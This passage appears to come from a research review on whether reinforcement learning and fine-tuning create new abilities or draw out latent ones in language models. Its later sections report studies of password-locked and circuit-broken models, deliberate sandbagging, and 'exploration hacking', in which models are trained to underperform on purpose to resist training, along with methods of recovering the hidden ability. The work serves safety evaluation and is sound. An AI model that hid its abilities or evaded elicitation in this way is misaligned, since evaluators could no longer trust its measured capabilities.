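If RLVR mostly makes a base model's probable solutions more frequent, a better way of sampling should achieve much the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which is designed to sample complete solutions in proportion to p^α, where p is the probability the base model gives to a solution. With α = 4, a solution that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

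A common shortcut, sampling at low temperature, applies the same power to each token separately, which can favour a different solution. Suppose one opening step leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, while another leads to two solutions with probabilities of 30% each. With α = 4, low-temperature sampling chooses the second opening 84% of the time, because its combined probability is 60%. Power sampling chooses the first opening 61% of the time, because it leads to the most probable complete solution.

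Nobody can calculate p^α for every possible solution, so Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes a block of 192 tokens, then repeatedly goes back to a random position and rewrites everything after it. A rule based on the two versions' probabilities determines which one to keep. The method uses about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but no training and no information about the right answer. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model trained on extra mathematics, the percentages of correct answers were:

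| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling achieved 87% of the gain from RLVR, and low temperature alone achieved two-thirds of it. The base model can therefore already supply much of what RLVR seems to add on this test. The programming comparison is less informative because the RLVR training covered only mathematics. For another model, Phi-3.5-mini, RLVR reduced the programming score from 21.3% to 13.4%, which left power sampling a low score to beat.

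*Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) describes a version of power sampling that runs more than ten times faster, and takes the earlier results as strong support for the view that reasoning is largely latent in base models. But Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that practical versions of the method don't sample from the target distribution, p^α. In one run that kept 64 partial solutions at a time, the final set had only six different beginnings.

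Simpler methods gave most of the benefit of power sampling. Talwar and colleagues had the base model Qwen2.5-7B write 16 low-temperature solutions to each MATH500 problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. This scored 67.2%, compared with 39.0% for ordinary sampling and 70.6% for a version of power sampling. Discarding the least probable partial solutions every 64 tokens raised the simpler method's score to 70.0%. These results weaken the theory behind power sampling, but they support the case for latent ability, because the simpler methods, like power sampling, don't use the right answers.

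Talwar and colleagues also trained models directly towards p^α. They used reinforcement learning with a reward of β(α − 1) log p, where β is the strength of the penalty for diverging from the starting model. They chose this reward because the ideal result is then proportional to p^α. The reward depends only on a solution's probability under the starting model. Training with α = 4 reduced pass@k at large k on MATH500, but training with α = 1.5 raised it above the starting model's. The starting model, an instruction-tuned Qwen, could evidently produce some correct solutions that it rarely sampled. A higher pass@k after training therefore doesn't prove that the training taught the model something new.

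The same experiment showed that probability is an imperfect measure of quality. Each extra token lowers the probability of the whole solution, and training the base Qwen2.5-7B model in this way made it write answers that were much too short.

### Training that reaches unsolved problems

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training could eventually take a model beyond the abilities it started with. In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for roughly 16,000 GPU hours on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Such training usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version. They periodically replaced that version with a recent copy of the trained model, so the model could move further from where it began.

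Scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 in logic puzzles. These are average scores per attempt, so they don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. Some of the gain on puzzles came from formatting, because the starting model had put its answers in a box instead of between the required tags. On some harder types of puzzle, the trained model often made little progress, which Liu and colleagues attribute to missing skills or background knowledge.

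ProRL, a related study by much the same team, did report that prolonged training let a model solve new problems. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, cite its results on puzzles with two-dimensional patterns of letters, on which the starting model had done poorly. They note that such evidence often comes from training on large, mixed sets of problems, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned and how.

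Sun and colleagues therefore designed a more controlled test, based on the old computer game Manufactoria. The model must write a program that sorts robots by the coloured symbols on a tape, for example by accepting every tape that contains a given sequence of colours. The researchers invented the programming language and the puzzles, and solutions to the original game existed only as pictures on old websites, so the model could hardly have memorised the answers. Guessing is also unlikely to work, because each program must pass all its test cases.

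The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Training with a right-or-wrong reward made no progress, as expected when every attempt fails. Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. The model improved for about 100 steps, then stalled while still writing almost no fully correct programs. When they switched back to the right-or-wrong reward, the success rate stayed below 1% for about another 450 steps and then rose sharply. The trained model solved all 100 test puzzles.

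This is the strongest evidence here that reinforcement learning can teach a new procedure. But the training and test puzzles were of the same type, so the model may have learned only one fairly narrow method. In separate tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, training helped with harder versions of familiar problems and with new combinations of skills, but much less when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

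### Reliable steps and longer chains

Improving a model's accuracy on single steps can let it solve long problems that it almost always failed before. If a problem has five independent steps, raising the success rate per step from 30% to 70% raises the chance of completing all five from 0.24% to 17%.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* tested this with disguised algebra. In one system, letters stand for digits in base 7, so going forward "ad" (3) and then back "ef" (33) is the same as going back "ec" (30). The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on chains of two to five. Before training, the models failed some of these chains in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6% of those chains at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on the chains they solved was about 60%.

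Guessing can't plausibly explain these results. Another of the four systems, for example, has 17,576 possible answers. The researchers also generated the problems themselves in unfamiliar notation, so the models are unlikely to have seen them. The success rate on whole chains correlated with the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

The researchers count the longer chains as a new capability because the untrained models practically never completed them. But training only on single steps can't have taught the models how to combine steps, so that part of the ability was probably already there. Training may have added different things to different models. Some of the untrained Llama and Gemma models also rarely succeeded at single steps, so they may have learned the rules of the algebra during training. Training also made Llama and Gemma models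 worse at some steps they had done well before.

Cai and colleagues used a curriculum, which means choosing training problems to suit what the model can currently do. They first gave the model 256 attempts at each problem. A stronger model then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that the first model had never or very rarely solved, and the researchers fine-tuned the first model on those solutions. Next, they applied GRPO to problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated this process three times for each of five models.

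On two years of AIME problems and MATH500, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while standard RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, the starting models failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 others that the starting models had solved.

The models may have learned new methods from the stronger model's solutions, so these gains don't show what reinforcement learning can do alone. Cai and colleagues compared the full process only with standard RLVR and the starting models, so it is unclear how much those solutions contributed. They also describe no check for lucky guesses, which are a concern because AIME answers are short, or for whether the publicly available test problems appeared in the models' training text.

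Some of the starting scores also look too low. A recent reasoning model from DeepSeek got only 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, compared with 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A limit on answer length or a strict marking rule could have hidden some of the DeepSeek model's ability. The single-attempt results are also inconsistent. One table gives the trained Qwen2.5-7B a score of 63.9% on MATH500 with one attempt, while another gives 46.1% for one attempt and 63.9% for two.

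### Whether "never sampled" means "absent"

If a model fails a problem in all of K independent attempts, its true success rate is below about 3/K, with 95% confidence. That limit is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 1.2% for 256. A model with a success rate of 0.24%, as in the five-step example, would fail all 128 attempts 73% of the time. With 2,000 attempts, it would almost certainly succeed at least once.

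Chance may also explain some of the 226 problems that Cai and colleagues' models newly solved. A starting model with a 0.5% chance of solving a problem would miss it in all 256 attempts 28% of the time, so the starting models would probably have solved some of the 538 problems too if they had been run again. This kind of chance doesn't explain the rise in average pass@256, because that average covers all the problems, including those the starting models had solved.

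The Manufactoria result is stronger evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities. The starting model failed in all 12,800 attempts across the 100 puzzles, so its average success rate was probably below 0.023%. At the study's usual setting of 768 attempts per step, the model made over 400,000 attempts before it mastered the puzzles. That is far more feedback than a model should need if it already knows the method and only has to learn when to use it.

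Even so, a model may fail under one prompt for reasons other than lacking the ability. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples and observed that the output was often badly formatted or made no sense. A better prompt or a different sampling method might have raised a success rate from nearly zero. To show that an ability is absent, researchers would need to try other prompts and sampling methods as well as draw more samples.

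All of these studies used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the reports of newly solved problems come from models with 12 billion or fewer. Larger models may have more latent skills to combine, and their developers can train them for much longer. The models that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 would make an especially good test, because their training text could not have contained the solutions and a checked proof is very hard to guess. However, their developers have not released them, so outside researchers can't measure how often the base versions would have solved the same problems.

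## What changes inside a model during fine-tuning

A model that fails a task thousands of times may lack the ability, or may have it in a form that never reaches its output. EDL doesn't show what changed inside the model. Some researchers therefore examine a model's internal computations before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only brings out an ability, most of what the ability requires should already be present in the untuned model.

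### Probes, interventions and comparisons

A language model processes text in a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, called its activations. The layer computes an update from these lists and adds it to them. The model calculates the probability of each possible next token from the final list.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from the activations, such as whether the statement the model has just read is true. The usual kind computes

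p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, w and b are trained numbers, and σ converts the result into a probability. If the probe is accurate on new statements, the activations contain the information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

The main objection to such evidence is that the model may not use the information a probe finds. For example, a model's activations may reveal the length of a medical question even though the length doesn't affect the model's answer. The probe may also have learned part of the task from its own training examples.

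Researchers can answer this objection with interventions, in which they change the activations while the model runs and see whether the output changes as expected. They can set a component's output to zero, add a chosen direction to the activations, or copy activations from another run, as in the experiment that made Pythia models copy number sequences slightly early. They also need to check that unrelated abilities are intact, because disabling an essential component can ruin any answer.

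Comparing a model's layers before and after fine-tuning shows where it changed most, but not what the changes do, since a small change can reverse an answer and a large one may affect only the style.

### A thin wrapper around an existing ability

The founding study, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024), used small models whose abilities the researchers had chosen. They built some with Tracr, which translates a written program directly into a model's parameters, and trained others on strings of letters generated by an artificial grammar. In the main experiment, a model first learned several tasks, including counting how often a given letter occurs in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b.

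They varied how often the model had been trained to count b's before fine-tuning. In the original training, b was the letter to count in 0.1%, 10% or 30% of the counting examples, and a was the most common one. They also added a shortcut to some of the fine-tuning data by using strings with exactly one more b than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

Models with more practice at counting b's generally learned to do it properly, even when most of the tuning examples allowed the shortcut. Models with very little practice tended to rely on the shortcut and failed on strings where it didn't work. Their accuracy at counting a's also fell sharply, so an ordinary test would have suggested that tuning had erased their ability to count them.

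Fine-tuning at a low learning rate had not removed the models' ability to count a's. When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons (the model's small computing units) from these models, the models counted a's well again and became worse at counting b's. The researchers call the part that tuning added a "wrapper". A probe could also read the number of a's from the tuned models' activations.

Jain and colleagues define a capability as something that a linear probe can recover from one of a model's layers, so the probe result alone would be enough to show that the model has the capability. But information a model can't use is arguably not an ability. The deletions are stronger evidence because they made the model itself give the right count. The researchers used correct answers to choose which neurons to delete, but deleting 15 neurons can hardly teach a model to count.

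They also tried to restore the ability by further training. After 10,000 steps of tuning on b, the models that originally had more practice with b needed only 100 to 1,000 steps to count a's again. Those with little practice needed about 3,000. A model that had originally learned to count b's took 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and succeeded only at the higher learning rate. The difference between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, but this is a strict comparison because a model that can count b's already has much of what it needs to count a's.

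The researchers repeated the test with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models in several ways to stop writing stories with a twist, then trained them to write twists again. The table shows the percentage of stories with a twist for the most effective of these methods, and for a control model that had never seen twists in its original training:

| Model | Before retraining | After 30 steps | After 300 steps | After 3,000 steps |
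|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twists removed, higher learning rate | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Twists removed, lower learning rate | 12 | 44 | 81 | 81 |
| Never saw twists | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

All three models rarely wrote twists at first, but the two that had once learned to write them improved faster than the control. Nearly all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each probably comes from only 16 stories, and chance could explain some of the differences. The loss is a more precise measure, and for those two models it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the control never reached.

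Whether fine-tuning only adds a wrapper around an old ability depends partly on the learning rate. At the higher rate, the probe recovered less of the old count from models that had relied on the shortcut. The experiments used very small models and narrow tasks, so they show that fine-tuning can leave a hidden ability intact, but not that it usually does.

### Which parts of real models change

In larger models, fine-tuning changes the last layers most. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) compared base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. It used a similarity score that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. In the largest model, the score stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56, then fell to about 0.94 in the last layer. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the parameters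 of the last layer changed about twice as much as those of the early layers.

This pattern fits the idea that tuning mostly affects how the model turns existing knowledge into words, but the layers that change most aren't necessarily the most useful ones to train. OLMo 2 7B scored 37.5% on the GSM8K mathematics problems with low-rank adapters in only one of the middle fifths of its layers, compared with 28% with adapters in every layer. Training only the last fifth of the smallest model lowered its score from 19% to 13.5%. Choosing the best of several arrangements somewhat exaggerates the gain from the middle layers, but tuning clearly does more than adjust the final choice of words.

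The researchers also swapped layers between the base and tuned versions of the 13-billion-parameter model. Inserting tuned middle layers into the base model raised its MMLU score by 0.003, while inserting the first or last 20% lowered it by 0.001 or 0.002. These differences amount to one to three questions in a thousand, which is too small to show which layers matter.

Researchers can make stronger interventions when they know what information to look for. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) gave base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from the run on the true statement into the run on the false one, one token and one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved from "false" towards "true". The tokens and layers where copying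 changed the answer were almost the same in the base model and Meta's fully tuned Instruct version, with correlations of at least 0.98 on all seven sets of statements.

Copying activations from the base model into the tuned one almost always worked, but copying them in the other direction often failed. The tuned model could therefore still use the base model's representations of facts, but had also developed representations that the base model could not use.

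Du and colleagues next calculated a "truthfulness direction" for each model by subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones. Adding or subtracting the base model's direction reversed the tuned model's answers about as well as the tuned model's own direction did. On statements about cities, the effects were 0.90 and 0.88, where 1 would be a complete reversal. The direction therefore affects the model's answers, rather than only being detectable by a probe, and it existed before tuning.

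The same training can evidently preserve one mechanism and substantially change another, in this case the one for refusing harmful requests. Adding the Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse all 100 harmless requests in the test, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only eight. In an intermediate version, tuned only on demonstrations, adding the base model's direction caused 85 refusals of harmless requests, but removing it did not reduce refusals of harmful ones.

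### How much tuning contributes to one response

The comparisons so far average over many prompts. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, measure how much fine-tuning affects a model's processing of a single prompt. At every layer, they give the base model's layer the same activations as the tuned one and record what each adds. The difference is the contribution of tuning at that layer. They then calculate

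TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

where P is the sum of the base layers' outputs for the last token, F is the sum of the differences due to tuning, and ‖ ‖ is the size of a list, found by adding up its absolute values. If P has a size of 300 and F a size of 100, TuCo is 0.25.

To check that F matters, the researchers multiplied it by factors from 0.75 to 1.25 while the model ran. Increasing it by 25% raised Llama 2 13B's agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%. They also chose the best multiplier for each MMLU subject using one set of questions and tested it on another. Scores rose in 71% of the subjects, with average gains of 1.0% to 2.7% depending on the model. These gains needed no further changes to the parameters, so the models probably already had the extra knowledge.

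As expected, TuCo was usually higher for conversations, which resemble tuning data, than for web text. In eight of nine models, a randomly chosen conversation had at least an 89% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen web extract. TuCo also tended to fall with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In four of six models, it was clearly lower for prompts that got a harmful answer than for those that didn't. This fits the idea that tuning is a wrapper around the base model, whose behaviour returns when tuning has less influence.

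TuCo measures only the size of tuning's effect, so it can't show whether tuning brought out an ability or taught it. Teaching a model a new tone might have a much larger effect than teaching it one medical fact. Nuti and colleagues use a related measure to prove an upper bound on how far the tuned model's final activations can differ from the base model's. But the bound includes a factor of (1 + K)^L, where L is the number of layers and K describes how strongly the base layers respond to changes in their input. If K is 1 and L is 32, this factor is about four billion, so a low value of the measure guarantees little in practice.

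### A test of latent self-assessment

A model that can judge how likely it is to be right could warn users about doubtful answers. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests whether Llama 3.1 8B already has some of this ability before fine-tuning the model for it. In the first task, the model states its confidence in an answer, which the researchers compare with the probabilities it assigns to the options when it simply answers the question. A model that gives one option 90% is more certain than one that gives four options about 25% each. In the second task, the model either answers a question or passes it on.

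The researchers made four predictions:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence already reflects the model's uncertainty before tuning on the task | It did so better than chance, and improved after instruction tuning and after tuning with a low-rank adapter |
| Training carries over between stating confidence and acting on it | Training the model to answer or pass also improved its stated confidence |
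| After training, a linear probe can read the uncertainty more easily from the activations present when the model states its confidence | It could, and the directions for stated confidence and for certainty about the answer aligned |
| Changing the activations along these directions changes stated confidence | It did, while the accuracy of the answers stayed largely the same |

The last result answers the objection to probes, because the signal affected what the model reported. The second result is also good evidence of an existing ability, because the training labels recorded only whether to answer or pass, so they could not have taught the model a scale of confidence.

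*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), however, reports that in ten models, stated confidence had essentially no correlation with accuracy before training. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which compared stated confidence with the model's own probabilities rather than with accuracy. A model that gives a wrong option a probability of 95% and states 95% confidence has reported its uncertainty correctly, but its confidence is a poor guide to whether the answer is right.

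After training, the ten models' confidence tracked their accuracy on questions similar to the training data. On less similar questions, their confidence mainly reflected how consistently they gave the same answer. Tuning may therefore have used an existing signal of consistency and taught the models when that signal was misleading, but only for familiar questions.

Gains from fine-tuning on one task don't always transfer to another, either. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) trained models either to state their confidence in one answer or to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on one task did not improve performance on the other, although both could in principle use the same internal estimate of confidence.

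### Facts a model can build on

A model may be able to recall a fact but not use it to learn something new. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, studied this by giving existing categories arbitrary new labels. For example, they assigned "crab" to every place in Europe and "zebra" to every place in Asia. They fine-tuned a model on some of the places, presenting the animals as emblems in an imaginary novel and never mentioning continents, then tested it on other places.

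If the model has learned that the emblem of Paris is a crab and correctly gives Munich a crab too, it must have relied on something the two cities already had in common. Fine-tuning taught it the label, but the grouping came from the base model. The design therefore separates what fine-tuning adds from what the base model already had, which most comparisons of scores before and after tuning can't do.

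Mehri and Schütze tested 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 relations, such as a place and its continent or a company and the city of its headquarters. For each relation, they measured how well a linear probe could read the answer from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but success on new examples varied greatly between relations. This success correlated strongly with the probe's accuracy, with coefficients of 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the model.

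The model's ability to recall the original facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. The probe's accuracy still had correlations of 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers accounted for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training examples and how common the names were. Replacing the animal labels with words from 13 other categories made almost no difference in the one model where they tried it.

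The tuned models' mistakes also resembled the probe's. If a model answered "zebra" for Munich, the researchers counted it as confusing Europe with Asia. The probe's three most likely answers accounted for 21.5% of such errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the wrong answers. The base model's top three accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

These results are good evidence that a probe can predict which relations tuning will generalise, but they don't fully answer the objection about use. The researchers did not test whether making a relation easier or harder to read changes how tuning generalises. The probe and the tuned model also learned from the same examples, so both may have relied on some other easily learned similarity, such as the typical form of Japanese place names. Still, the results are a reason for caution when tuning fails to generalise,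 because the model may encode the facts in a form that this kind of training can't easily use.

### When tuning builds new connections

Some evidence that fine-tuning only strengthens existing mechanisms comes from tasks the model could already do. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. The components that already did this became stronger, and others began doing it too, but no new mechanism appeared, even after longer training. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that GPT-2 was already about 98% accurate on this task, so it had little left to learn.

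One study used five kinds of mathematics problem that its models initially did badly on, including sums, number sequences and lowest common multiples. At each stage of tuning, it examined the circuit, the set of components and connections that accounts for most of the model's behaviour on the task. In Pythia 1.4B, the components stayed much the same, while the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components did. The model seems to have learned new procedures by combining existing parts in new ways, rather than just adding a thin wrapper around what it could already do.

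The size of this rewiring is uncertain because Wang and colleagues kept only the most important 5% of connections, so a connection that rose from just below the cut-off to just above it would count as new. They also found that when they altered the problems slightly, the base model's circuits changed much less than those of a network with random parameters. The base model therefore had some relevant structure, even though it usually got the answers wrong.

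Training for long reasoning also seems to bring more of a model's existing components into use. *Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) compared circuits before and after training and found that fine-tuning on written reasoning added many attention heads to the circuit. Reinforcement learning with GRPO added relatively few, and these changed repeatedly during training. This fits the evidence that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more frequent. The added heads were already in the base model, but outside its circuit. Some of the difference between the circuits may reflect style, because the study traced them on different text, using the base model's ordinary answers and the reasoning model's more conversational openings.

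Their interventions gave mixed results. Disabling some of the new heads in a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2025 AIME from 26.6% to 16.6%, or three problems out of 30. In a 7-billion-parameter model, doing so raised the score from 43.3% to 46.6%. Disabling about ten heads that had appeared during the researchers' own fine-tuning often reduced scores almost to zero. But disabling heads associated with trivia questions in the 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced its scores on all four reasoning tests to zero, so such a drop doesn't prove that the disabled heads were specific to reasoning.

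Park and colleagues then went back to the model from before GRPO and changed the strength of the heads that this training had brought into use. Strengthening them by 30% raised the model's score on the MATH problems from 56% to 60%, as one would expect if the training had worked by amplifying them. But halving their strength raised the score even more, to 63%, while reducing the 2024 AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%. The heads clearly affect how the model does mathematics, but the experiment doesn't show that the training improved the model by strengthening them.

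## Tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities, and their use in safety evaluation

When researchers look for an ability in an ordinary model and don't find it, they can't tell whether the model lacks it or their methods are too weak. To test the methods, they can hide a known ability in a model and measure how much of it each method brings back. They often report the result as the share of the lost score that a method restores. If a model scores 20% while the ability is hidden and 80% when it is available, a method that raises the score to 65% has restored 45 of the 60 lost points, or 75%.

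### Locking an ability behind a password

Greenblatt and Roger built password-locked models, which show a hidden ability only when the prompt contains a password. They fine-tuned a strong model on two copies of the same problems. In the first copy, each prompt began and ended with the password, and the model learned to reproduce a strong model's answers. In the second, it learned to reproduce a much weaker model's answers. Most prompts in the second copy contained a wrong password, such as a remark about catching a swordfish, so the model had to learn the exact wording of the right one.

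The usual password was a sentence saying that the problem was special and needed care. It did not help solve the problem, so a model that succeeded with it must have had the ability already. Greenblatt and Roger would not count a prompt that supplied the ability, such as one with a French–English dictionary in a translation test.

The locked models had about 7 billion parameters. The four main tasks were writing code (3,837 problems), solving MATH competition problems (12,500), explaining what was wrong with code (3,726) and answering MMLU exam questions (15,439). The researchers then tried to recover each ability without the password.

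### Recovery with good and bad demonstrations

On the three tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred examples, probably because its multiple-choice answers are single letters, which provide little information and are easy to memorise. One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so the training must have brought out an ability that was already there. The excess description length (EDL) should be low when training does this.

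Training worked less well when the demonstrations came from a weaker model. Locked models trained on answers from Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B itself but often much worse than they did with the password, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and Roger point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A model that learns to imitate a weaker one may still have abilities that the training did not bring out.

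Training in one domain usually unlocked hidden abilities in others. After training on 512 demonstrations from one category of MATH problems, the model did as well on the other categories as if it had been trained on all of them. Training on coding also improved mathematics, and training on mathematics improved coding. This generally worked even when each domain had its own password, although the results for MMLU varied by subject. Gains on other subjects are better evidence of elicitation than gains on the subject the model was trained on.

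Some of the recovery may have occurred because the locks were fragile. Fine-tuning on the weak model's answers, which were no better than the locked model's usual output, slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks. These gains were much smaller than those from good demonstrations, so fragility can't explain most of the recovery.

### When only a reward is available

Greenblatt and Roger tried several kinds of reinforcement learning for cases where nobody can write a good demonstration but a program can check the answers. In one, the model attempted 640 problems in each round, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64 attempts. Over 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and code criticism.

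Reinforcement learning worked less well on MATH, because the 1-billion-parameter model that the locked model imitated almost never solved the problems. When the researchers locked a model to output random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing, as expected if no attempt earns a reward. Fine-tuning first on a few demonstrations of middling quality often made reinforcement learning faster and more successful.

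In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models to resist reinforcement learning more directly, by deliberately underperforming on certain biosecurity or AI research tasks while keeping their performance on related ones. Reinforcement learning failed to recover the hidden abilities, but supervised fine-tuning on good examples recovered them quickly. Greenblatt and Roger's locked models still attempted each problem as a weak model would, and some of those attempts succeeded, whereas Jang and colleagues' models avoided the successful attempts that training would have rewarded. A failed reinforcement learning run is therefore poor evidence that an ability is absent.

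### Comparing prompting, steering and fine-tuning

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., ICML 2025) compared several methods of bringing out hidden abilities in multiple-choice questions and coding. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026) reports that prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out these abilities in that study, though only fine-tuning worked for coding, and that steering the model's activations failed.

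Le and colleagues challenge the verdict on steering. They calculate the average difference between a model's activations when it answers well and when it is locked, which gives a direction v. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount of v to the activations. Their method, reference-grafting, instead sets the position along v to a chosen value:

h′ = h − (h · v)v + tv

Here h is the list of activations, v has length 1, h · v is the current position along that direction, and t is the average position when the model is unlocked. They did this in five layers of each model and tested it on eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice science questions. The table shows the lowest and highest share of the hidden ability that each method recovered, as a percentage:

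| Method | Lowest of 11 models | Highest of 11 models |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 90 | 103 |
| Reference-grafting | 94 | 101 |
| Setting the position along v to zero | 6 | 101 |
| Adding random noise to the parameters | 0 | 3 |
| Changing a random direction | 0 | 1 |

In one Qwen model, the average position was −28 when locked and 68 when unlocked. As the researchers moved it from −28 towards 68, the score stayed low until about 61% of the way (roughly 31), then rose sharply. Setting the position to zero covers only 29% of the distance, so it recovered about a third of the ability in this model. Ordinary steering can also fall short of the threshold where the score rises.

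Reference-grafting uses the same few numbers for every question, so it can't supply the answers. Its success is therefore even better evidence than the success of fine-tuning that the locked models already had the knowledge. In the password-locked models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, it also recovered 99% and 94% of the hidden ability in two Mistral models, but only 44% in a Gemma model.

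Results on coding were less consistent. Reference-grafting recovered 92% to 105% of the hidden coding ability in three models specialised for code, but only 39% in a general Qwen model. It also made the Qwen model worse at coding even with the password. Le and colleagues built these locked models themselves, so the results don't show whether the method would work on the coding tests in *The Elicitation Game*.

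The method is limited in practice because it requires knowing what the model's activations look like when unlocked. Two to five pairs of locked and unlocked examples are enough, and they can come from another subject. Le and colleagues recovered about 90% of a model's hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects with a few unlocked examples from school science, but only about 28% without any use of the password.

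### A harder way to hide an ability

Hofstätter and colleagues also used circuit-breaking, which adds a second stage of training to a password-locked model. This stage changes the model's internal activations as well as its answers when the password is missing.

When Le and colleagues built such a model, reference-grafting left it slightly worse than before, and no other method they tried, including fine-tuning, recovered more than 19% of the hidden ability. But the model still had the ability, since it scored within four points of the original when given the password. Removing the adapter that contained the second stage of training also restored the ordinary lock. Someone who tried only these methods and didn't know about the password could easily have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

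The measured recovery also depended on the scoring method. Le and colleagues tested reference-grafting on a circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues. It seemed to recover 89% of the ability when they looked only at which answer the model preferred. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the share fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers.

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested more methods on the locked and circuit-broken Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, not the share of the ability recovered:

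| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Beginning the answer for the model | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Random noise | 15.6 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter | 39.2 | 21.5 | 55.2 | 34.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 28.2 | 17.8 | 58.4 | 29.4 |
| Adjusting selected attention heads | 52.3 | 51.6 | 57.1 | 39.2 |

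On the ordinary locked models, prompting did much better than fine-tuning, which seems to contradict the other studies. The amount of training may explain the difference. In their other tests, Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned on only 4 to 16 demonstrations, drawn from MMLU. If they used a similar number here, it was probably too few, since Greenblatt and Roger needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. The results also varied a good deal between runs. No method did best on all four models, so it makes sense to try several before deciding that an ability is absent.

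Niyigaba and colleagues measured which attention heads tended to vary together when a model was instructed to answer correctly and when it was instructed to answer wrongly. They selected the heads that lost the most connections within their group. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model instructed to answer wrongly, turning off the selected heads for a single token raised the MMLU score from about 24% to 53%. Turning off the same number of random heads gave a score of 22%. Disabling heads adds no knowledge, so the correct answers must have come from the rest of the model.

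### An audit in which the testers did not know the answer

The researchers in these experiments knew which models had hidden abilities. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set up a more realistic test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, at the UK AI Security Institute with Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI. Sandbagging is when a model conceals its true ability in a test. One team built five models, two of which had hidden abilities, and a second team tried to find out which two.

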